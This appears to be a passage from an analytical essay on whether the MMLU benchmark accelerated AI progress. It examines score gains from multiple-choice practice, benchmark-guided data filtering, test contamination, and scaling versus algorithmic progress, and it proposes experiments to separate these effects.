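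Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers compared copies of the older models that had practised with copies that had not. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher, so practice alone can produce a gap as large as the one between the generations. In the second, the researchers changed the format of the test. MMLU usually shows the model all the options together. A "cloze" test instead shows only the question and takes as the model's answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. With MMLU in cloze form, the newer models no longer had a significant lead. They also had no lead on ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense), which normally use the cloze form. When the researchers rewrote those two tests in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points.

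The pattern held for chatbots as well, and less cleanly for MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question:

| Models and test | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 56 base models, MMLU | 7.3 points | −0.5 |
| 36 chat models, MMLU | 6.3 | close to 0 |
| 56 base models, MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 (significant) |
| 56 base models, MMLU-Pro cut to four options | 4.9 | 1.6 |

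The lead that remained on MMLU-Pro could reflect real ability, or it could be another effect of format. Most of the practice questions had four options, so a model trained on them may be less likely to choose G. When the researchers removed six wrong options per question, the lead shrank and was no longer significant, which supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

There are some reasons for caution about the main result. A modest real gain is possible even though the result was not significant. A second version of the analysis estimated the part of the newer models' lead not explained by practice at −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The 95% range is about −2.2 to +1.4 points, so as much as a fifth of the lead could have been real. Newer developers also tended to train small models on far more text than is efficient, since small models are cheaper to run. This should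 have lowered their scores at equal computation. Better data might have offset this effect, in which case there was real progress despite the equal scores. All 56 models have public weights, so the result applies directly to Llama and Qwen but only indirectly to GPT-4 or Claude.

The result also doesn't show that developers trained models this way to raise MMLU scores, since training on instructions makes a chatbot better at following them, which customers want. But higher scores do seem to have become a goal in themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the makers of early chat models, including Meta with Llama 2 Chat, cared mainly about which answers people preferred, and Meta's report gave no benchmark scores for its chat versions. Within about a year and a half, developers were openly using this stage of training to raise benchmark scores.

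The researchers do not consider this cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage, and the organisers responded by letting everyone do so. But practice makes the scores badly misleading to outsiders. With newer models, the best score available for a given amount of computation seemed to have risen well above its November 2023 level, but the gain shrank by a factor of six once all the models had equal practice. Rankings also changed, by 4.8 places on average and by up to 16. The rising scores of open models in 2024 were probably not a sign that developers had learned to get more knowledge out of the same computation.

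Similar effects have since turned up in tests of reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family with fine-tuned versions of it. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average, but almost all of the lead vanished once reinforcement learning made every model familiar with the task. The exception was DeepSeek's distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model. They kept their advantage, so a higher score after fine-tuning can reflect more than familiarity with the task.

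### Choosing training data by the score

Data selection is the most plausible way MMLU could have improved models' real abilities. Pretraining data largely determines what a model knows, and developers need some measure to tell good data from bad.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tried to extract the best possible training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained more than 70 small models that were identical except for their data, and compared them on eight benchmarks, including MMLU. The result was FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens. To make a more educational version, they used a Llama 3 model to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and ran it over all of FineWeb.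 FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages that scored at least 3, less than a tenth of the text.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33% on MMLU after training on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb, and 37% after training on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Its ARC score rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next best public dataset required about 300 billion for a similar score. Penedo and colleagues used benchmarks to decide how strict the filter should be. They chose a cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, and other tests, such as HellaSwag, so they weren't simply maximising MMLU.

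A second project turned the search for good training data into a competition. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives entrants a pool of 240 trillion tokens and a fixed training recipe. Entrants may change only the data, which is judged by how the resulting models score on 53 tests. MMLU is one of three headline measures, chosen because people already used it to compare leading models. The other two are the average score on all 53 tests and the average on 22 of them that give steady results even for small models.

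Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments and found that filtering mattered most. A model with 7 billion parameters scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU after the same amount of training, depending on the details of the filter. Their best filter was a simple classifier that kept the 10% of pages most similar to a set of good examples. The examples were instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. These worked better than examples from Wikipedia or books.

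DataComp-LM trained a model on 2.6 trillion tokens that scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 66.2%, but its training used 6.6 times as much computation. The two models were even closer on the average of all 53 tests, at 45.4 and 46.3. This suggests that the DataComp-LM model gained real ability with much less computation, though the comparison slightly overstates the saving because Meta spent a lot of its computation on making a small model as good as possible.

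It is harder to tell how much of the gain was general. Li and colleagues also trained models of equal size on equal amounts of FineWeb-Edu and of their own data:

| Training data (7 billion parameters, 280 billion tokens) | MMLU | Average of 22 tests | Average of all 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 37.3 | 41.9 | 24.5 |
| DataComp-LM's own selection | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |

The two averages use a scale on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. On that scale, MMLU rises 18 points, from 16.4 to 34.4, while the averages rise by about 7. The better data therefore improved all the scores, but improved MMLU much more. MMLU's format is a likely reason. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, models without special practice began to do better than guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. These two models used about 1.1 × 10²², so text full of questions and answers could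 easily push a model over that threshold. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, a reduction of more than 95%.

The threshold also limits how much MMLU can have influenced this kind of research. Developers run most of their trials on small models because large ones are expensive, and Li and colleagues found that results from small models predict the ranking of datasets at larger sizes very well. But a small model usually scores near chance on MMLU, so researchers can't use its score to judge the data. When Li and colleagues compared types of filter using models with 1.4 billion parameters, they reported the two averages and left MMLU out. In experiments on small models, then, other tests guided much of the research, and MMLU served more as a check on larger models.

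Changing how the test is run can avoid this problem. Penedo and colleagues got 37% from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues got 26.3% from a larger model trained with more computation on the same FineWeb-Edu data. The two teams can't have scored the test in the same way. Penedo and colleagues probably used a method closer to the cloze form, which doesn't require small models to choose a letter. If so, their four-point gain is better evidence of knowledge than the same gain in the usual format would be.

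*SmolLM2* (2025), the technical report on a small open model, compares the two collections directly. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU, ARC and another school science test, while training on the DataComp-LM data gave better results on HellaSwag and a second test of common sense. The team chose a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM, which nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the school-type tests. Even without MMLU, the two science tests would have favored FineWeb-Edu. Earlier researchers had also recommended educational text, and Penedo and colleagues were following them. MMLU probably made the case for such data more convincing, but someone would likely have thought of using it anyway.

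All of this evidence concerns open projects. The leading companies matter most for acceleration because they are the most likely to build dangerous systems first, but they keep their data methods secret. Google's and Meta's reports on Gemma and Llama 3 show that large companies also select data by benchmark scores, but they don't show how much weight the companies gave MMLU.

### Whether models had memorised the answers

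Leaked answers would make much of this discussion pointless, since a model that had seen them could answer correctly without knowledge or practice. The 2020 results are good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised the test. It did far better on US foreign policy than on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Answers to chemistry questions are no harder to memorise than answers to foreign policy questions, so if GPT-3 had memorised the test, it should have done well on both.

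Hendrycks and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation. A model should predict the wording of a question unusually well if it has seen that question before, so they compared how well GPT-3 predicted the wording of each subject's questions with how many it got right. Memorisation should have produced the highest scores in the subjects whose questions it predicted best, but the correlation was negative, at −0.43 without worked examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. They also noted that most of their questions came from documents or websites that kept the answers on separate pages.

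This argument is convincing for GPT-3, whose pretraining ended before the questions were collected into a test. It is much weaker for models from 2023 or later, because by then anyone could download the whole test with its answers. Hard subjects would also still have lower scores if only some of the answers had leaked. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the questions in every subject. If it would score 80% on foreign policy and 30% on chemistry without memorised answers, it now gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84% on foreign policy and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% on chemistry. Chemistry still looks hard, even though memorised answers have raised its score by 14 points. The pattern of scores can therefore rule out memorisation of the whole test, but not a leak of this size. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of contamination in law and formal logic, which are among the harder subjects.

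Two later experiments give better evidence of how much leaks mattered. Li and colleagues searched their training data for pages that contained an MMLU question and at least one of its options, deleted the matching text and trained the model again. Its score went from 51.8% to 52.7%, so the leaked questions they found had not been raising it. The search would miss reworded questions, but it also flagged plenty of harmless text, so it probably missed few exact copies. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put questions from two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, into MMLU's format, and newer models did better on both. Memorised MMLU answers would not help with either benchmark, so practice with the format explains the improvement.

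Some models surely learned some of the answers. But among open models, this contamination seems to have affected MMLU scores less than practice did, and neither made AI much more capable.

### Competing for the headline number

By 2025 the leading companies had mostly stopped competing over MMLU scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models that year, and ranked them by how many developers and announcements used them. MMLU came tenth overall and MMLU-Pro fourth. MMLU ranked first among the ten fully open-source models, whose developers publish much more than the finished model, and 35th among models that customers can use only through the developer's own service.

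Another count seems to contradict this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and marks seven of them as using MMLU and one as using MMLU-Pro. The seven include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The counts probably differ because Baack and colleagues looked only at public announcements and left out technical documents such as model cards. Companies apparently kept running the test and recording the results after they stopped publicizing them. A score in a long technical document puts much less pressure on rivals than one a chief executive announces.

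A company that does badly on one benchmark can also advertise another, which makes it less urgent to catch up on any particular score. Of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Companies probably had fewer alternatives in 2023 and early 2024, when Google and Meta cited MMLU as their main evidence of progress, so the pressure to raise MMLU scores was probably greatest then.

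It is still unclear what effect that pressure had. It accelerated AI development only if some company bought more chips, hired more researchers or released a better model sooner because of its MMLU score, and there is no good evidence that any did. The cheapest way to respond to a rival's higher score was to train a model on more multiple-choice questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with finished models for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining them. This is mildly reassuring about acceleration, because a company under pressure to raise a score will usually try the cheapest method first, and this one did little to make AI more dangerous.

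### What a turn toward knowledge left out

Training data shifted somewhat toward broad academic knowledge, at least in open datasets. FineWeb-Edu's filter strongly favours pages about education, history, culture and politics, and cuts pages about entertainment, travel, property, business, finance and law. It selected for educational material in general, and the prompt behind it specified knowledge at the level of primary and middle school. The cuts to business, finance and law show that the filter was not modelled on MMLU, which has sections on professional law, accounting and marketing.

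Such a filter has drawbacks. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and most of the online discussion that Penedo and colleagues tried, including tweets in African American English. Too strict a filter also lowers HellaSwag scores. Li and colleagues admit that their models were weaker at code and mathematics, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding. Both they and the SmolLM2 team used several tests, so they could see where their models were getting worse. Developers who looked only at MMLU would have missed this. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to the data for their final model, and SmolLM2's developers mixed in more conversational text.

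MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model can carry out a long task. Of the benchmarks that companies advertised in 2025, all 12 that tested strategic planning were released that year. Companies seem to have begun advertising this skill late, though older planning tests may have dropped out of use. If MMLU kept some researchers working on exam questions when they would otherwise have built agents, that was good for safety, since agents are probably riskier to speed up. This benefit would have been unintended, and there is no direct evidence for it. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to build agents as soon as the underlying models were good enough.

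Safety research may have been neglected too. The Center for AI Safety has argued that anyone who wants to popularise a new area of research needs a benchmark for it, because benchmarks capture researchers' attention. By the same reasoning, a very popular test of general knowledge draws attention away from problems that have no good test, which in 2020 included most of the problems that worry Hendrycks. In a position paper, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue more broadly that when one rule decides which ideas succeed, ideas that do not fit it cannot survive. They think this is especially harmful to work on making AI aligned and interpretable, which may depend on discoveries that nobody can specify in advance. They object to judging research by benchmarks in general, not to MMLU in particular. MMLU strengthened that habit, but GLUE and ImageNet had established it years earlier, and an idea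 that raised no score would have had trouble getting attention in 2020 even without MMLU.

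## Whether scaling would have brought the same gains without MMLU

Developers may have aimed for higher MMLU scores without gaining much from doing so. Many researchers think AI models improve mainly through scaling, which means training larger models on more text with more computation. If they are right, MMLU only measured gains that had other causes, and the same models would have arrived at about the same time without it.

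Scaling would have brought the same gains without MMLU only if companies had still been willing to buy the same amount of computation and able to use it equally well. The fact that models trained with more computation get higher scores is not enough to show this.

### A model older than the test

The dates support the scaling account. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, four months before MMLU came out, so nobody could have chosen its data or methods by their effect on MMLU scores. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest version scored 43.9% with worked examples in the prompt, about 19 points above guessing, and 37.7% without them. The three smaller versions scored around 25% with or without examples. OpenAI had trained all four in much the same way, and the largest had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so size is the obvious explanation.

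GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, about 61 points above guessing. GPT-3, which was built before MMLU existed, had already achieved almost a third of that gain.

The jump from chance to 43.9% was probably less sudden than it looks. On HellaSwag and SuperGLUE, the smaller versions of GPT-3 were already well above chance, and scores rose more steadily with size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, with other models, that a small model can know many answers and still be bad at picking the right letter. But this affects only how sudden the rise looks. OpenAI could not have trained any version of GPT-3 specifically for MMLU.

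UnifiedQA, which beat GPT-3 on MMLU despite being a fraction of its size, also predates the benchmark. So both better methods and greater size could raise MMLU scores before developers had the test to aim at. But neither model shows whether developers would have done as well over the next three years without it.

Hendrycks and colleagues called it "unclear" whether larger versions of existing models would solve MMLU, partly because people write much less about specialised subjects than about everyday life, so the training text might run out.

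### The climb from 2020 to 2023

Scores still rose quickly. Gopher and Chinchilla, two of the models that raised the record between GPT-3 and GPT-4, came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The computation figures in this table are the usual estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (operations) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
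| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | secret | secret | secret | 86.4% |

The newsletter Understanding AI continues the series with 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. It starts with GPT-2 at 32.4%, but Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned that copy of GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions, so the early climb looks smoother than it was.

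The first three rows fit the scaling account badly. Computation less than doubled between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, but the score rose by almost 24 points, so something else must have caused most of that gain.

The cause of Chinchilla's gain is well documented. DeepMind trained many models of different sizes and fitted a formula for their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. The formula adds a fixed minimum to two terms, one that shrinks as the model gets more parameters and one that shrinks as it is trained on more text. DeepMind could then work out the best balance of parameters and text for any amount of computation. Gopher turned out to be far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU for nearly the same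 computation.

The Chinchilla result was one of the most important efficiency improvements of those years, and DeepMind found it by measuring loss. DeepMind then used MMLU to show others that the new model was better. It would very likely have developed Chinchilla without MMLU.

The next two years are harder to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released two years after Chinchilla, used slightly more computation and scored slightly lower on MMLU, though Meta had given up some efficiency to keep it small. Even so, two years of competition over MMLU doesn't seem to have taught developers to get much more out of a given amount of computation. But DataComp-LM's developers, who used benchmarks to help choose their data, came within four points of Chinchilla's score with less than a fifth of its computation.

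OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at well over ten times Chinchilla's. Scaling probably explains much more of the 19-point gain from Chinchilla to GPT-4 than of the 24-point gain before it.

### One factor behind many scores

The scaling account also has statistical support. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Ren and colleagues used this to give each model a single score for general capability. Their method has four steps:

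1. They made a table of scores with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 benchmarks. MMLU was one of the 12, along with tests of mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense.
2. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.
3. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
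4. They calculated the sum for each model and used it as the model's capabilities score.

Llama 3 scored 4.58 with 70 billion parameters and 1.10 with 8 billion, while a Qwen model with half a billion scored −7.56. This score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table, and for 78.3% in a separate set of 27 base models.

These percentages follow almost directly from the correlations between the benchmarks, so they aren't a separate discovery about the nature of AI. If every pair of 12 benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component would explain a share of (1 + 11*r*)/12. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between their capabilities benchmarks, which gives 70.2%, very close to the actual figure. Under the same assumption, each benchmark would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the general factor. MMLU's correlation is unlikely to be much lower, because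 it is one of the broadest of the 12.

Ren and colleagues found or estimated the training computation of 21 of the 26 chat models, then checked how closely various safety tests correlated with computation and with the capabilities score. On MT-Bench, a test of how helpful a chatbot is in conversation, the correlations were 79.8% with computation and 78.7% with capability. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, they were 61.5% and 62.1%. These results are so similar that computation and capability must rank the models in nearly the same order. Hendrycks has put the correlation between the two at roughly 95%.

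The correlation is strong partly because the models differ so much in size. Almost any sensible measure will put models in about the right order when some have half a billion parameters and others more than a hundred billion. The correlation would be lower among models of similar size, which are the ones a developer compares when choosing between two sets of training data.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto also found that a few underlying abilities predicted most scores across about 100 public models. Within one family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of computation. But some families gained much more ability than others from the same amount of computation, so computation is a much better predictor of the difference between two Llama models than of the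 difference between a Llama model and a Qwen model.

A single factor also hides differences in what models are good at. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) cites an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second component, which Burnham named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often are. BenchMIRT, a 2026 project of the research institute AI2, likewise separates several abilities. These differences probably result from what each company chose to work on. If a company's choice of goals can shape its models this visibly, a goal that all companies shared could have shaped all their models, and comparing companies would not reveal it.

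### How much of the frontier computation explains

The most thorough case for scaling comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and tried to explain their scores on MMLU-Pro with this equation:

*ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε*

Here *y* is the model's score after an adjustment for guessing, and *C* is its training computation. The left side is the score in log-odds, a scale that stretches the ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. *δ* is the same for all models released in the same period and represents progress that the whole field shared. *ν* is the same for all models from one company and represents its private methods. *ε* covers whatever is specific to a single model.

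Ten times more computation added 0.79 to the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues then broke down the rise in the adjusted score from 30.2% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the best model at the start of their data, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, the best at the end.

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More computation | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| The company's own methods | +0.3 |
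| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

On these figures, computation alone could have produced the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computation explains 80–90% of performance among the best models of the time.

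The true share may be lower. The figure for GPT-4.5's computation, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outsider's estimate. If the real figure were a tenth of that, the contribution of computation would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. The rate of 0.79 may also be too high for large models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times more computation added only 0.47, and at that rate the move from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any of the outside estimates, scaling was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. The ranking of causes therefore seems fairly reliable, but the figure of 80–90% is much less certain.

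Away from the frontier, computation matters less. Across all 809 models, it explains 32% of the variation in scores. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their computation as models at the 10th. The computation needed by the smallest model from a major developer that could reach an adjusted score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 over the period.

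The same equation also gives an estimate for the years before 2022. At 0.79 per tenfold increase in computation, the extra computation between GPT-3 and Chinchilla should have added about three points to the MMLU score. Even twice that rate would have added fewer than seven points, while the actual gain was almost 24. These numbers are approximate because MMLU and MMLU-Pro are different tests, but scaling cannot have been the main reason for progress on MMLU in its first year and a half.

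### What the correlation leaves out

All of these results share a more basic weakness as evidence that MMLU contributed little to the gains. Scores could be strongly linked to computation even if the test had a large effect, provided that it helped all developers about equally.

Suppose that three companies train models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and that without MMLU the models would score 40, 55 and 70 on some measure of real ability. If all three companies use MMLU to pick better training data and each model gains five points, the scores become 45, 60 and 75. Both sets of scores correlate perfectly with the logarithm of computation, and the slope is the same. Someone who saw only the second set would conclude that computation explained everything, although using MMLU had added five points to each score.

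Mertens and colleagues' equation does a little better because it separates periods. A gain that all companies made at the same time would appear as shared progress, so anything MMLU contributed in this way is mixed in with every other idea that spread through the field in the 7.5-fold improvement. But MMLU came out two years before their data begin. An effect already present in 2022 would raise every model in the sample equally, and the constant *β₀* would absorb it.

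The equation also takes computation as given, although companies chose to pay for it. If an investor financed a larger model because of high MMLU scores, the equation would attribute the resulting gains entirely to scaling and none of them to MMLU.

MMLU probably didn't lead companies to buy much more computation, because they had a good reason to buy it before MMLU existed. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, showed that a model's loss falls predictably as computation grows. Researchers inside a company can also use loss to follow progress without any public test. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out material from its own codebase. An investor would probably find a rise from 44% to 86% on a set of exams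 easier to understand than a fall in loss, but many other demonstrations could have shown the same progress, and by 2023 ChatGPT had shown it to the general public.

Loss is less useful for choosing training data. A model trained mostly on encyclopedias will predict an encyclopedia well and an argument on Reddit badly, whatever its general ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on collections of text from different years, and explain that they couldn't compare the models by loss because the data varied. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, most of them multiple-choice. Developers therefore need benchmarks much more for decisions about data than about size.

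### The case for better algorithms

How much MMLU could have contributed beyond those decisions depends on how much of AI's progress came from sources other than computation. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and define it as getting the same ability from less computation. The name is slightly misleading, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes the filtering of training data as well as improvements to the models themselves.

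Patel and Han measured the effects of better data and better model designs separately, by pairing public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public model designs from each year. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text, and that the main value of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible. Still, most of the measured gain came from improving the data, and developers can use benchmarks to guide that work.

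Ho and colleagues estimated the overall rate for leading models. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to computation:

*capability = k log C + b*

The constant *k* is the gain from more computation when nothing else changes, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama generation, which share a training method, gave a *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

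Frontier capability grew by about 0.55 units a year. It would have grown by about 0.3 if computation had stayed fixed, so algorithms accounted for a little over half of the progress. But this estimate is very uncertain, because the three Llama generations give quite different values of *k*. Growth at fixed computation could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so algorithms could account for less than a fifth of the progress or for about nine tenths. Ho and colleagues point out that computation and new ideas arrived together, which makes it hard to separate their contributions.

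Other estimates differ even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an earlier finding of about threefold algorithmic progress a year for 2012 to 2023 with its own figure of 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. The higher figure is for reaching a level that another model has already reached. Followers can copy methods and learn from the leader's outputs, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast the leaders were progressing.

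Jared Kaplan, one of the discoverers of scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best in the world in some respect. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. That is a reason to distrust the outside estimate for GPT-4.5 as well, although Anthropic may simply be more efficient than OpenAI.

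Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss at the end of pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The differences in scores came from the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well.

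Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models such as o3 out of their main analysis because they had no data on how much computation these models use for reasoning. When they put ten of them back in, scaling was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Ho and colleagues, whose data include many reasoning models. Computation quite possibly caused most of the progress up to 2024, and algorithms most of it since then.

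### Why more room for benchmarks is not evidence for MMLU

If algorithms matter this much, benchmarks probably matter too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work, and models it as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45. Neither input is useful unless researchers can recognise a better result, which requires some kind of measurement.

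Suppose, for illustration, that without MMLU algorithmic progress would have been 5% slower for three years. The field would have lost about 55 days of algorithmic progress. If algorithms are responsible for 54% of all progress, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, AI as a whole would have been about 30 days behind. If they are responsible for only 15%, the middle of the range that Mertens and colleagues leave for everything except computation, it would have been about 8 days behind. With the ledger's invented benefits and its middle figure for harm per day, MMLU breaks even at 8 days and is clearly harmful at 30. The dispute about computation can therefore change the answer, but only if the 5% is roughly right, and the dispute provides no evidence about that number.

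The timing also makes it hard to credit MMLU with the recent gains, because OpenAI's models gained less than four points on it in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference equal to almost two years of average progress. Nearly all of that improvement was in a range that MMLU could hardly measure. Kaplan writes that algorithms have dominated recent progress, but most of that progress came after MMLU had stopped being much use to the leading companies.

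Ho and colleagues found that growth in frontier capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. If MMLU had been an essential guide, one might expect growth to have slowed rather than risen once models saturated it. The finding is weak evidence, since their method also detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contain none. Reasoning models and harder tests arrived in the same period, so the loss of MMLU may have slowed progress slightly without anybody noticing, but it wasn't a serious obstacle.

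That leaves late 2020 to early 2024, when MMLU was most informative and methods improved a lot, as the jump from GPT-3 to Chinchilla shows. But the clearest improvement came from studying loss. Among open models, practice with multiple-choice questions accounts for most or all of the apparent gain in efficiency after November 2023. MMLU could still have contributed through the selection of training data, where developers did use it, though nearly always alongside other tests.

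### A comparison that could separate the two accounts

An experiment could measure MMLU's effect on data selection fairly directly. Two teams would get the same raw text, training recipe and amount of compute. One would choose its data using a set of benchmarks that includes MMLU, and the other would use the same set without it. (Removing every benchmark would test a scenario that nobody thinks likely.) Each team would then train a larger model on its chosen data. Both models would get equal practice with multiple-choice questions and then be tested on tasks that neither team had used, such as programming jobs or reports that take many steps to write.

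If scaling explains nearly everything, the two models should do equally well on the new tasks. If the first is better only at exam questions, MMLU mainly taught developers to build models that pass exams. If it is better at everything, MMLU helped them build more capable AI, and we can convert the advantage into time. Suppose the second team needed 5% more computation to catch up. With algorithmic efficiency improving sixfold a year, that gap equals ln 1.05 / ln 6 of a year, or about ten days.

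DataComp-LM already supplies the pool of text and the fixed recipe, and Patel and Han's design shows how to vary one cause at a time. The main difficulty is size, because small models score close to chance on MMLU in its usual format. A cheap version of the experiment would therefore have to use the cloze format, and its result might not apply to large models. The teams would also have to repeat the whole process several times, because an advantage of 5% could easily be luck.

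A cheaper study could use old models whose weights are public. MMLU has sections on astronomy and marketing but none on geology or music theory. Researchers could write questions on the missing subjects, in the same format and at the same level, and give them to models from 2020 to 2024. Scaling should have improved scores on the covered and missing subjects at about the same rate. If scores on the covered subjects improved faster, developers were steering toward MMLU's content or had leaked answers in their data, and new questions on astronomy and marketing would help tell which. This method would miss broader effects, such as those of a data filter that favours educational text, which helps with geology as much as with astronomy.

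Neither study would show whether a good MMLU score ever led a company to buy more chips or start a larger model sooner. Any evidence of that would be in the companies' budgets and messages from 2021 to 2023.

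## Which tests developers would have used instead

Developers tested language models before MMLU existed and would have kept testing them without it. A replacement that tested something other than academic knowledge could have steered developers toward more dangerous abilities or less dangerous ones.

A likely replacement for MMLU had to be available at the time, leave the best models room to improve, cost little to run and give a single number. A human score that people outside the field could understand also helped, because a comparison with lawyers makes a better headline than a gain in reading comprehension. MMLU met all of these conditions, although its expert score was an estimate.

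### Tests that already existed

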